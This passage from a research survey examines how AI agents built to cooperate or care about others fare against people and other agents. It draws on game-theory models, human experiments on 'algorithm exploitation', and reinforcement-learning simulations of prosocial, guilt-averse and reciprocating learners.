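Some people are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get an extra 3 in satisfaction when both sides cooperate, so they want to cooperate if the other person is likely enough to do so. Nobody can see anyone else's type. Without AI, cooperation is possible only if at least half of the population are conditional cooperators. Below that share, conditional cooperators also defect to protect themselves, and everyone gets a payoff of 1.

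Now each person chooses an AI agent. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can do either. Both sides see which kind the other has chosen before they act. When a conditional cooperator with a moral AI meets another conditional cooperator, the other one cooperates too, because it is now safe. The moral AI's user gets 6, including the satisfaction, when she would otherwise have got 1. When she meets a selfish person, she gets 0 instead of 1. If nobody else has adopted the moral AI and conditional cooperators make up a share x of the population, adopting it is worthwhile when

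5x > 1 − x

or when x is greater than 1/6. Moral AI can therefore bring about cooperation when conditional cooperators make up between a sixth and a half of the population, where they could not have cooperated without it. In general the cutoff is

(P − S) / (R + b − S)

where R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection, S the payoff from cooperating with a defector, and b the extra satisfaction.

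If 40% of the population are conditional cooperators, then in equilibrium 70% of those cooperators adopt the moral AI. The other conditional cooperators keep the unconstrained AI and use it to cooperate with people who have the moral one. The average material payoff is 1.31 for conditional cooperators and 2.12 for selfish people. Both groups are better off than when everyone got 1, but selfish people have gained much more.

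In Ao and Wu's model, the type with the higher material payoff gradually becomes more common, so the conditional cooperators decline. As they become rarer, the moral AI becomes less attractive to those who remain. When they make up 20% of the population, only a fifth of them use it, and once they fall to 1/6, none do. Everyone then defects again and earns 1, but the conditional cooperators' share has fallen from 40% to 17%. Without the moral AI, both types would have kept earning 1 and that share would have stayed at 40%.

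Ao and Wu contrast this with Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument that AI systems with fewer constraints may outcompete others because they can behave well when it is useful and still take other profitable actions. In Ao and Wu's model, people adopt the moral AI because it is constrained, but it disappears because it makes selfishness more profitable.

Two imperfections in the technology move the cutoff in opposite directions. If people can see the other side's choice of AI only half the time, the cutoff rises from 16.7% to 33.3%. The moral AI then disappears sooner and does less damage, because the share of conditional cooperators stops falling at the cutoff. If the constraint is visible but fails 10% of the time, the cutoff falls to 15.5%. A user whose constraint has failed can defect against someone who trusts her, so the moral AI stays attractive for longer and the share of conditional cooperators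 falls further.

Ao and Wu also consider letting people look at the other side's AI and refuse to deal. If someone refuses, both sides get less than 3. In one equilibrium, everybody, including selfish people, adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. They all get 3, so neither type does better than the other. There are also equilibria in which selfish people still do better, but none in which conditional cooperators do. Refusal is therefore a remedy only if it becomes general practice, which a marketplace could require of its members but a single company with a moral AI could not.

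The model's conclusion depends on people's preferences changing in response to material payoffs. If that took generations, the moral AI might remain useful for a long time. But companies that choose agents for commercial reasons could see within a few months that unconstrained agents were earning more and switch to them.

### Samaritan and discriminating AI

In Ao and Wu's model, AI agents act for people. Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, instead treat AI agents as extra members of the population, which people meet and can imitate. They compare a Samaritan AI, which always cooperates, with a discriminatory AI, which cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. The people in the model play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and from time to time compare their payoff with someone else's. They copy the other's behaviour with probability

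1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in payoff))

where the difference is the other's payoff minus their own. The number β is how strongly payoffs influence people. At β = 0.1, a person copies someone who earns 1 less almost as readily as someone who earns the same (48% of the time compared with 50%). At β = 5, this happens less than 1% of the time. Booker and colleagues describe societies with a low β as slow-moving and those with a high β as fast-moving.

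Samaritan AI makes a defector who is looking for someone to copy more likely to see a cooperator, but it gives people no added incentive to cooperate, since it also helps defectors. Discriminatory AI does add an incentive because it rewards cooperators, but it doesn't set an example for defectors, since it treats them as they treat others. If discriminatory AI agents make up a share α of the population, and the benefit and cost are again 3 and 1, the payoff from cooperating is 3α − 1 higher than the payoff from defecting, so people do better by cooperating once α is above 1/3.

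For a very large population in which everyone can meet everyone, the model's equations give the share of AI agents needed for everyone to end up cooperating:

| β | Samaritan AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 33% |
| 1 | 63% | 33% |
| 5 | 99% | 33% |

Samaritans do better than discriminatory AI when people give little weight to payoffs, and worse when people give them a lot. This agrees with what Booker and colleagues found for populations of 100 people. Even when only 30% of the population are Samaritans, about a quarter of the people cooperate at β = 1. With the same share of discriminatory AI, eventually nobody cooperates.

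The published version of this research, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), adds that cooperation increases when people can recognise the AI agents and disregard how well they perform. A Samaritan earns less than the defectors around it, so someone who compares payoffs will usually not copy it, but someone who ignores its payoff may. If people ignore only the AI agents' payoffs, the share of Samaritans needed at β = 5 falls from 99% to 66%.

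Two features of the model make the AI agents look better than they might in practice. Discriminatory AI predicts perfectly who will cooperate, except in an extension that allows for mistakes. Also, nobody has to cover the AI agents' losses. In a fast-moving society with few Samaritans, almost everyone defects, so each Samaritan loses 1 in nearly every encounter. A government might accept those losses to set an example, but few companies would.

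Samaritans can also do harm when people interact only with their neighbours. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, simulated 100,000 players on a grid, each with eight neighbours, and replaced up to half of them with bots, about 90% of which always cooperated. Without bots, cooperators on such a grid can survive when the temptation to defect is weak, because they form clusters in which they mostly help each other. When players strongly preferred to copy successful neighbours, adding bots reduced cooperation among the players, probably because a defector next to a cooperating bot gets a steady payoff whatever its other neighbours do, and those neighbours then copy it.

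By contrast, when players chose a probability of cooperating and then acted on it at random, adding bots almost always increased cooperation, however strongly players preferred to copy successful neighbours.

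## Experiments with people

The people in these models follow simple rules when they meet a cooperative machine. Experimenters have tested how real people behave by paying them to play similar games with AI partners.

### Exploitation without mistrust

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reported nine online experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. Each person played one game, once, with an anonymous partner, and knew whether that partner was a human or an AI. The AI partners had no other-regarding term. The experimenters programmed them to cooperate as often as people did with each other in the same game, so if participants treated an AI partner differently, they did so because it was an AI and not because of how it behaved.

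The first four experiments used these games, with points worth 2 cents each:

- Trust game: the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then give both of them 70, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.
- Prisoner's dilemma: both players get 70 if they cooperate and 30 if they defect. A lone defector gets 100 and the partner gets 0.
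- Chicken: this is the same, except that two defectors get 0 each and a lone cooperator gets 20. It therefore pays to cooperate with someone who defects.
- Stag hunt: two cooperators get 100 each, a lone cooperator gets 0, and a defector gets 50 whatever the partner does.

The experimenters also asked participants what they expected their partner to do:

| | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
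|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People cooperated significantly less with AI than with humans in the prisoner's dilemma, in Chicken, and as second players in the trust game. The other gaps between humans and AI in the table are not statistically significant.

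People might cooperate less with an AI because they expect it to let them down, or because they expect it to cooperate and feel freer to exploit it. The trust game separates these explanations best, because the second player already knows that the partner has cooperated and so can't defect out of mistrust.

In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, players choose without knowing what their partner will do, so their choices can depend on what they expect. Among participants who expected their partner to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI. In Chicken, the figures were 73% and 57%. Mistrust alone would not explain why people cooperated less with the AI in both games, because someone who expects a defection does better to defect in the prisoner's dilemma but to cooperate in Chicken.

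People were hard on the AI only when they could gain from it. Most cooperated in the stag hunt, where defecting against a cooperator would have put them ahead by 50 points to 0 but earned them 50 points less than cooperating. If they had simply wanted to beat a machine, they should have defected there too.

Even when people cooperated with an AI as often as with a human, they were more likely to explain their cooperation with the AI by selfish reasons and their cooperation with the human by mutual benefit.

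The second players' choices matter most to an agent's principal. An AI that trusts a person gets 70 points 34% of the time and nothing otherwise. This averages about 24 points, less than the 30 it would get by ending the game. A human who trusts another human averages about 53. The AI and its partner together earn about 114 points when it trusts, compared with 60 when it doesn't. By the measures set out at the start, the AI's cooperation backfires for whoever receives its points, but it doesn't reduce total welfare.

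### Taking advantage of kindness

Trusting someone can be purely selfish, because the first player gains if the second player reciprocates. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a "reciprocity" game to test how people respond to an act of kindness. It has three steps:

1. Player one ends the game or lets it continue.
2. Player two ends the game or hands the final decision back to player one. Player two has nothing to gain by handing it back, because ending the game secures at least as much.
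3. Player one either splits four stars equally, at 50 cents per star, or takes all four.

Of those who played with an AI, 91% let the game continue, which makes sense only if they expected the AI to be kind. When the AI was kind, only 22% of them split the stars, compared with 43% of those who had a kind human partner. More than half therefore exploited the human too, but a larger share exploited the AI. The 22% and 43% figures come from only about 50 people in each group.

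Participants who took everything from a kind AI reported feeling much less guilty than those who took everything from a kind human. Karpus and colleagues suggest this may be because people see a human's cooperation as a sacrifice that deserves something in return, but think a cooperating machine is only doing what someone programmed it to do. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, similarly suggest that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to return the favour. If this is right, building altruism into an agent has a drawback, because people would give the agent little credit for concern that its developer put there.

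### Who loses the points

One objection is that the AI had no use for its points. Participants could gain real money by taking them without harming anyone, so their behavior may have been sensible. They might treat an AI agent very differently if a person stood to lose.

Four of the nine experiments partly address this. They repeated the trust game and Chicken with 636 people, and the experimenters told half of them that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. People still exploited the AI in the trust game, but in Chicken they cooperated more than before. Karpus and colleagues attribute the increase partly to less exploitation and partly to greater caution, perhaps because these experiments took place during the COVID-19 pandemic.

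A more direct test comes from von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*. They reviewed 160 earlier studies of people playing with machines and found that 132 had told participants nothing about what happened to the machine's earnings. In their own experiment, 899 people each made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money, one of which was better for themselves. Some had a passive partner, while others made their choices after the partner had made a kind or unkind move. The experimenters varied who received the partner's earnings:

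| Partner | Who receives its earnings | Sharing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human | the partner | 30% |
| Machine | another participant | 24% |
| Machine | the machine's programmer | 24% |
| Machine | participants aren't told | 14% |
| Machine | the machine itself | 13% |
| Machine | nobody | 9% |

People who had no information shared about half as often with a machine as with a human. Naming a human who would get the money closed nearly two thirds of that gap. The lack of a human recipient therefore explains most of the difference, but people still shared less when the money went to a person through a machine.

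People who weren't told where the machine's earnings went behaved much like those who knew the machine kept them. Von Schenk and colleagues compared these participants' answers with a follow-up survey and concluded that people form self-serving beliefs about where the money goes. This is a problem for deployed agents, which nearly always act for someone. A supplier negotiating with a purchasing agent could easily convince itself that only the machine will lose, and not the company the agent buys for.

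The company could try to prevent this by making clear who bears the agent's losses. However, the recipients in the experiment were individuals, and people may care less about a company's money. Participants exploited the AI that earned money for an institution, which suggests that they might.

### Other countries and other labels

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. They translated the original instructions and compared the results with the American ones:

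| | Japan: human | Japan: AI | US: human | US: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Participants' reported feelings fit this pattern. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, about the same as those who had exploited a human. Americans rated theirs at 0.7 for exploiting an AI and 1.5 for exploiting a human.

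Karpus and colleagues describe algorithm exploitation as "absent in Japan", but their data don't establish this. When Japanese participants knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 69% cooperated with a human and 61% with an AI. The researchers estimated that their experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. They have better evidence that exploitation is weaker in Japan than in the United States, although the difference between the countries was significant only in the trust game. An earlier experiment, reported in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019), also counts against a simple national explanation, because people in both countries cooperated less with machines, and the ethnicity of a machine's virtual face could reduce this bias.

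*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024) seems at first to contradict the original result. Its 402 participants played the prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and by gender. They cooperated with humans 52% of the time and with AI 49% of the time, which isn't a significant difference.

The participants' predictions show why the gap was so small. In about 21% of their decisions with AI, people defected against a partner they expected to cooperate, compared with 14% with humans. In 30% of their decisions with AI, they defected because they expected the partner to defect, compared with 34% with humans. The lower mistrust of AI offset much of the greater exploitation. An experiment that measures only how often people cooperate could therefore miss the exploitation.

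Across human and AI partners, people also exploited those labelled female more often (about 20% of decisions) than those labelled male (about 11%). But a male label wouldn't help an agent much, because people cooperated with only 40% of male partners, compared with 59% of female ones. When people defected against male partners, it was mostly because they expected those partners to defect. Exploitation made up a larger share of the defections against female AI partners than against any other group. Giving an agent a female persona may therefore lead people to cooperate with it more but also to exploit it more.

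### One round for a dollar or two

In the American experiments, participants received 50 cents for taking part and could earn at most $2 more. A second player in the trust game gained only 60 cents by exploiting the partner. These small stakes make the percentages a poor guide to what would happen with larger sums, though the comparison between humans and AI remains valid because players could gain the same amount by exploiting either. If the second player could gain $6,000, many more people might exploit a human as well, and the difference between how often they exploit humans and AI could shrink even as exploitation became more common.

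The games also limited participants to pressing one of two buttons. Participants couldn't test the AI for weaknesses, try again or tell others what had worked. People who deal with a deployed agent can do all of this, so the experiments may understate the risk. They may also overstate it, because the AI couldn't refuse to deal with a participant again, and participants had no contract or reputation to lose.

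Judging by these experiments, people who expect an AI to be kind won't necessarily be kind in return. Karpus and colleagues warn that people could more readily decide to exploit AI if companies and legislators publicise that it is benevolent by default. A company can't use the experiments to estimate how much money its agent would lose.

### When the AI can retaliate

If the same partners meet repeatedly, the AI can make exploitation less rewarding. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) tested this with 234 participants at two British universities. Of these, 180 played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, knowing it was a chatbot, and the rest played each other. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players got 30 points if they cooperated and 17 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the partner got 0. After every round there was an 80% chance of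 another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Each participant played seven games.

Against a partner that always cooperates, a player who always defects can expect 5 × 37 = 185 points per game, compared with 150 for cooperating. Against a partner that plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move, a player who always defects can expect only 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. GPT-5.2 roughly played tit-for-tat. It nearly always cooperated in the first round, rarely defected first, and punished defections for longer than people did.

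Retaliation alone wasn't enough to make most people cooperate. Without chat, participants cooperated in 49% of rounds, and about 40% of participants appeared to defect unconditionally, although this earned them less. They may not have realised how the AI would respond. Mutual cooperation rose from 34% of rounds in the first three games to 52% in the last three, which suggests that some of them learned.

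Talking to the AI increased cooperation much more. When participants could chat with it before each game, they cooperated in 84% of rounds. Chatting before every round raised this only to 85%. That was about 8 percentage points higher than when people played each other with the same opportunity to chat. Anwar and Georgalos found no sign there of the "machine penalty", people's tendency to cooperate less with machines.

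Location may explain some of these differences, because the games with chat against the AI took place in Lancaster, while the games without chat and those between humans took place in Birmingham. No humans played each other without chat, so it is impossible to say whether 49% is unusually low. Anwar and Georgalos also estimate that 40% of participants who could chat with the AI before every round cooperated with it unconditionally, compared with 15% who did so with a human. But the AI defected so rarely against them that it is hard to tell unconditional cooperators from conditional ones.

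GPT-5.2 behaved as a conditional cooperator, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat an AI that never retaliated. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, come closer to testing this. They gave AI agents selfish, cooperative or fair personas and had 1,152 people interact with them. Only the fair agents, not the selfish or cooperative ones, got people to cooperate as much as they did with other humans.

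Other research also suggests that people cooperate more with machines when their behaviour has consequences. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) report that rewards and punishments help people overcome biases against cooperating with partners they assume to be machines. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against learning algorithms. Economic theory gives a threshold for when cooperation should be possible in such games, and this threshold predicted people's choices better when the algorithm maximised profit.

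Communication had already proved useful before modern chatbots. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) tested a learning algorithm called S# in repeated games without telling people whether they were playing it or a human. Mutual cooperation doubled when the players could send each other short preset messages. S# sent more threats than people did.

Hiding the algorithm's identity may have increased cooperation. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which bots got more cooperation than humans did in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but lost this advantage when people knew they were bots. People in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment cooperated even though they knew they were playing with AI. Free conversation may explain the difference, or people may have become more used to dealing with AI.

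### Help and effort

In all these games, people exploit a partner by taking more than their share. The rotten kid theorem and the Samaritan's dilemma concern how people behave when they expect someone to help them later. Experimenters have tested these ideas only with human givers.

Peters, Unur, Clark and Schulze tested the rotten kid theorem with real families in 1997, according to *Children's Altruism in Public Good and Dictator Experiments*. They used a public goods game, in which each person divides some money between a private account and a shared fund. Suppose every dollar in the fund pays 50 cents to each of four family members. A child who contributes a dollar loses 50 cents, but the family gains a dollar overall. If the parents will even out the money afterwards, a selfish child should contribute everything.

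The children in the experiment gave less than their parents did, and their contributions generally fell as the game was repeated. This is evidence against the theorem's account of how families behave, but the reason may be that the theorem's conditions weren't met, rather than that its logic is wrong. A selfish child has no reason to contribute if the parents don't adjust pocket money to reflect what each child won in the experiment.

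Experimental results on the Samaritan's dilemma are more encouraging than the theory. In *Do informal transfers induce lower efforts*, Alger, Juarez and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment in rural Mexico in which people worked at a real task and could receive or owe money depending on the outcome. The experimenters chose the groups and fixed the payments, so participants could decide only how hard to work. Such payments tax success and subsidize failure, which should make a selfish person work less, but participants didn't reduce their effort.

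People also seem to respond to whether somebody chose to help them. In another laboratory experiment, participants could make an effort to avoid a bad outcome, knowing they would receive some financial support if it happened. As the support became more generous, participants cut their effort less when another person had volunteered it than they did under purely monetary incentives. As a result, their expected wealth was 5.5% higher and 37.3% less volatile.

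These experiments suggest that the Samaritan's dilemma is weaker when recipients feel they owe something to the person helping them. An AI agent may not benefit from this, because people in the reciprocity game felt less guilty about exploiting a kind AI than a kind person, and did it more often. They might also slack off more when the help comes from an AI. A supplier that would be ashamed to live off a longtime buyer's generosity might feel no shame when the generosity comes from the buyer's AI purchasing agent.

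## Simulated learning agents with a stake in others' rewards

A supplier can exploit an agent's concern without knowing that it exists, by trying different approaches and keeping the profitable ones. Simulations of learning agents show how this happens, because researchers can set each agent's λ exactly, let the agents play thousands of rounds and see what their partners learn to do.

Most of these simulations use reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. To give it a stake in a partner's reward, the developer changes the number it learns from. A common version is

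training reward = (1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

This is the standard formula with λ = α/(1 − α), so α = 0.5 means equal concern (λ = 1). All weights in this section are converted to λ.

### Prosocial learners in a stag hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, tested this reward in a game where it works well. In a stag hunt, each player either hunts or forages. If h is the payoff when both hunt, c the payoff from foraging while the other hunts, m the payoff when both forage and g the payoff from hunting alone, then

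h > c ≥ m > g

For example:

| | Other hunts | Other forages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| Agent forages | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

As in the stag hunts described earlier, the only obstacle to both agents hunting is doubt about whether the other will hunt. By hunting rather than foraging, a selfish agent gains 1 if its partner hunts and loses 3 if its partner forages, so it hunts only if it estimates the chance of its partner hunting at above 75%. Two learners that start with lower estimates will both forage, see each other forage, and lower their estimates further.

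An agent with λ = 1 also counts the 4 that its partner loses when left to hunt alone, so joining a hunting partner is worth 5 to it instead of 1. It hunts if it thinks the chance that its partner will hunt is above 37.5%. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either player's concern for the other widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. In their simulations of the two-player game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. A developer who cares only about its own agent's reward could therefore still gain by making the agent prosocial.

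In this game, a partner without the other-regarding term does not necessarily exploit an agent that has it. If the agent hunts while its partner forages, the agent loses 3. The partner gets 1 whether the agent hunts or forages, so the agent's concern for its partner gives it no reason to hunt alone. If the partner always forages, the agent learns to forage too.

This changes if a forager does better next to a lone hunter than next to another forager. If c were 1.5, an agent with λ above 6 would hunt whatever it expected its partner to do. A partner that learns would soon join the hunt, but one that doesn't would keep foraging at the agent's expense. Peysakhovich and Lerer advised making the agent selfish if its partner can't adapt, and warned that a prosocial agent may be exploited in games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

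The results were weaker in larger groups. When five agents each played with all the others, a single prosocial agent had little influence, although it had a lot when placed at the centre of a star-shaped network. In another game, five agents chose how much effort to put into a project that was only as good as the smallest contribution. Even when all five were prosocial, they coordinated poorly. This fits the example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, in which concern for each other stops two agents from lowering their quality but doesn't get them to raise it.

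Chance experiences during training also affected whether agents learned to cooperate. In one grid game, a plant gave 1 point to whoever picked it young, but 2 points to both players if someone picked it ripe. Making one agent prosocial helped, because its partner often came across ripe plants by accident and learned to wait. In another game, a stag chased the nearest player and penalized anyone who met it alone. Agents were usually penalized in their first encounters with it, so even a prosocial agent learned to run away unless its partner was prosocial too.

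### Guilt and envy over shared resources

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave learners a dislike of inequality and put them in groups of five in two video-game worlds:

- Cleanup: apples grow in a field only if someone leaves it to clean a polluted water supply. Cleaning earns nothing, and anyone can eat the apples.
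- Harvest: apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and never grow back in a patch that the agents have stripped bare.

In both, an agent could pay 1 point to fine another agent 50. Each agent learned from

own reward − envy × (average lead of the others) − guilt × (average lead over the others)

where each average counts anyone who isn't ahead (or behind) as 0. Only guilt is an other-regarding term, since a guilty agent benefits when those behind it catch up. Envy works the other way.

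When all five agents in Cleanup had the guilt term, two of them regularly cleaned and the group collected many apples, while ordinary selfish learners failed. Part of the benefit came from faster learning. Free riding brings an immediate reward and does its damage later, so a selfish learner struggles to connect the two, but a guilty agent loses utility as soon as it gets ahead. When Hughes and colleagues delayed this signal, the benefit disappeared.

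The approach worked only if nearly every agent had the guilt term. Hughes and colleagues described these agents as "quite exploitable", because selfish members of a group could eat the apples while the others cleaned.

Envy did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent among five was enough to protect the apples. The best results came with an envy weight of 5, at which each point of another agent's lead lowered the envious agent's utility by 1.25. The envious agent therefore gained much more utility than it lost by giving up 1 point to take 50 away from an agent that was well ahead, and the others learned to pick fewer apples. Envious agents are willing to punish, while altruists tend to lose that willingness. But the fines wiped out a large part of what the group had gained by protecting the apples.

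### Negotiators

*Prosocial or Selfish?* (Sunder, Vig and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to negotiate over which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each side had its own values for the clauses, some positive and some negative, and the two exchanged offers until they agreed or reached 30 offers. A selfish agent's reward was the points it earned. A "prosocial" agent received its points only if both sides gained and no other deal would have helped one side without hurting the other; for any other deal it lost half a point. Its reward therefore depended on the quality of the deal but put no weight on its partner's score.

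Sunder and colleagues also trained a mixed agent that chose at each turn which of the other agents' offers to make. Its reward was the sum of both sides' scores, so it is the only one of these agents with a true other-regarding term (λ = 1).

The table shows average scores, as a fraction of the maximum, against the toughest selfish agent and against people:

| Agent | Agent's score, tough opponent | Opponent's score | Agent's score, people | People's score |
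|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial, trained with a prosocial partner | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Prosocial, trained with a selfish partner | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Selfish, trained with a prosocial partner | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Two prosocial agents trained together scored about 0.65 each, much more than a prosocial agent scored against the tough opponent. But the selfish agent in the third row did no better against that opponent, because that pair reached a deal only 59% of the time, compared with 90% or more for the prosocial agents.

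In negotiations with people, the selfish agents outscored their human opponents by a wide margin but scored hardly more than the prosocial agents did. The toughest agent scored 0.58. Prosocial training therefore barely reduced the principal's payoff, and most of the difference was in what the other person got. The experiment was small, with 38 of the researchers' colleagues negotiating three times against each agent, so small differences in these scores mean little.

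The mixed agent learned to open selfishly and become more generous as time ran out, whoever its opponent was. It did not learn to be tough with tough opponents and generous with generous ones. Its routine still offers some protection, because an opponent who wants the generous offers has to wait for them.

### Predicting exploitation without preventing it

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a smarter altruist would notice that its partner is exploiting it and stop helping it. The study separates how well an agent predicts its partner from how much it cares about its partner. Its agents use active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which an agent picks the actions it expects to minimise a quantity called free energy. In this study, this amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the two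 players' expected payoffs, plus a bonus for learning about the partner when the agent's learning module is on.

The agents played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the partner gets 0. When both agents had the same weight, cooperation rose steeply with it:

| λ of both agents | Rounds in which both cooperated |
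|---|---|
| 0.43 | 20% |
| 0.67 | 53% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2.3 | 99% |

Albarracin and colleagues then compared three types of agent. The first was selfish and made only a simple prediction of its partner's next move. The second was also selfish, but used experience to update its estimates of how cooperative, responsive and caring its partner was. The third learned in the same way and had a weight of λ = 1.5.

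When two caring agents played each other, both cooperated in 95% of rounds. Two selfish agents with the learning ability almost never did, so understanding a partner doesn't by itself produce cooperation. When a caring agent played either type of selfish agent, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and it scored 4.99 points less per round. Over 100 rounds, the selfish partner earned almost 500 points and the caring agent almost none. Two selfish agents would have earned about 100 each. The caring agent's principal therefore lost about 100 points, while the two agents' total rose from about 200 to almost 500.

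The caring agent predicted this. In a further test against a partner that always defected, its predictions were almost perfect, and it still earned nothing. The payoffs explain why. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, which is worthwhile only if λ is above 2/3. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, so λ only has to be above 1/4. The agent therefore has more reason to cooperate as it becomes surer that its partner will defect. If its λ is between 1/4 and 2/3, it prefers to cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators.

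Planning further ahead helped with partners who responded to the agent's behaviour, but changed little with those who didn't. With λ = 0.43, an agent that considered one round at a time cooperated with a tit-for-tat player 47% of the time. When the agent planned two rounds ahead, it cooperated 95% of the time and earned more, because its plan accounted for the other player returning its cooperation.

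The simulation is very simple, and the agents couldn't leave or change their weights. Given the payoffs, an agent that cared this much was almost certain to be exploited. But the result rules out one easy fix, which is to leave the altruism as it is and add a better model of other people.

### Letting evolution choose the reward

All of these developers set the weights by hand. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) let evolution set them, again in Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent learned from its own apples plus an extra reward, which a tiny neural network calculated from how many apples every player had recently received. Depending on the network's settings, other players' success could raise an agent's reward, lower it or leave it unchanged. The agents learned their policies within each lifetime. The settings evolved more slowly,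 as those from agents that collected more reward spread through a population of 50 with small random changes.

The extra reward helped little when Wang and colleagues grouped agents at random. Without it, groups ended up with nothing in Cleanup and roughly 400 apples in Harvest, which is what agents get by grabbing everything as fast as they can. With it, they did no better in Cleanup and only somewhat better in Harvest. Agents that clean earn less than those that stay in the field and eat the apples, so their settings die out, as unconditional altruists do in models of selection.

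Wang and colleagues found two ways around this. One was assortative matching, which groups agents with others that have recently been similarly cooperative. Cleaners then mostly shared apples with other cleaners, and the groups did very well. Matching didn't help agents that lacked the extra reward, so both the matching and the reward were necessary.

The other was to give all five members of a group the same reward network. Each agent's policy still spread according to the apples that agent collected, but the reward network spread according to the whole group's total. A network that made agents exploit each other would lower that total and disappear. Even when matched at random, these groups did as well as the assortative ones and as the agents that Hughes and colleagues had tuned by hand.

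Each solution assumes something that is hard to arrange between companies. Assortative matching needs a reliable measure of cooperation. In Cleanup, Wang and colleagues measured cooperation by the time an agent spent cleaning. In Harvest, they counted an agent as cooperative if it had earned less than its group's average, so an incompetent agent would also have qualified. Sharing a reward network requires control over every agent's objective. A company could share one among its own agents, but an outsider's agent would have a different objective and could take the apples. The simulated agents could also see exactly what the others had earned, which competitors rarely reveal.

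### A weight that follows the partner's conduct

If a fixed weight is the problem, agents could adjust it. Albarracin and colleagues propose this as the next step for their agents, which already estimate how much a partner cares about them. An agent could raise its λ towards partners that seem to care and lower it towards those that don't.

If two agents each set their λ to their estimate of the other's, any weight they share is stable, including 0. A few early defections could therefore leave both permanently selfish. Agents that start generous would avoid this, but a patient exploiter could cooperate until the other agent's weight has risen and then defect. Its gain would depend on how quickly the other agent lowered that weight.

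Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, built learners that work on a similar principle, which they call Reciprocators. A Reciprocator keeps a running account with its partner:

1. After each action by the partner, it estimates how much better or worse off the action has left it, compared with what the partner usually does. It adds this to the balance.
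2. It estimates in the same way how much its own actions have helped or harmed the partner, and subtracts this.
3. It receives a bonus equal to the balance multiplied by the effect of its next action on the partner.

The balance acts as a changing λ. If the partner has helped by 3 and the Reciprocator has returned 1, the balance is 2, and the Reciprocator values each unit of the partner's reward at two of its own. Returning another unit lowers the balance to 1. If the partner has harmed the Reciprocator, the balance is negative, and the Reciprocator earns a bonus for hurting the partner back. A learning partner then finds that it gets more reward by helping the Reciprocator than by harming it.

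Zhou and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with negative scores. Two ordinary selfish learners averaged −1.98 each. When one of them faced a Reciprocator instead, it averaged −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03, so both did far better. They also tested a more powerful opponent that had learned over many training runs how to steer other learners. It exploited an ordinary learner, scoring −0.65 against −1.88, but had only a slight advantage over a Reciprocator, scoring −0.98 against −1.06.

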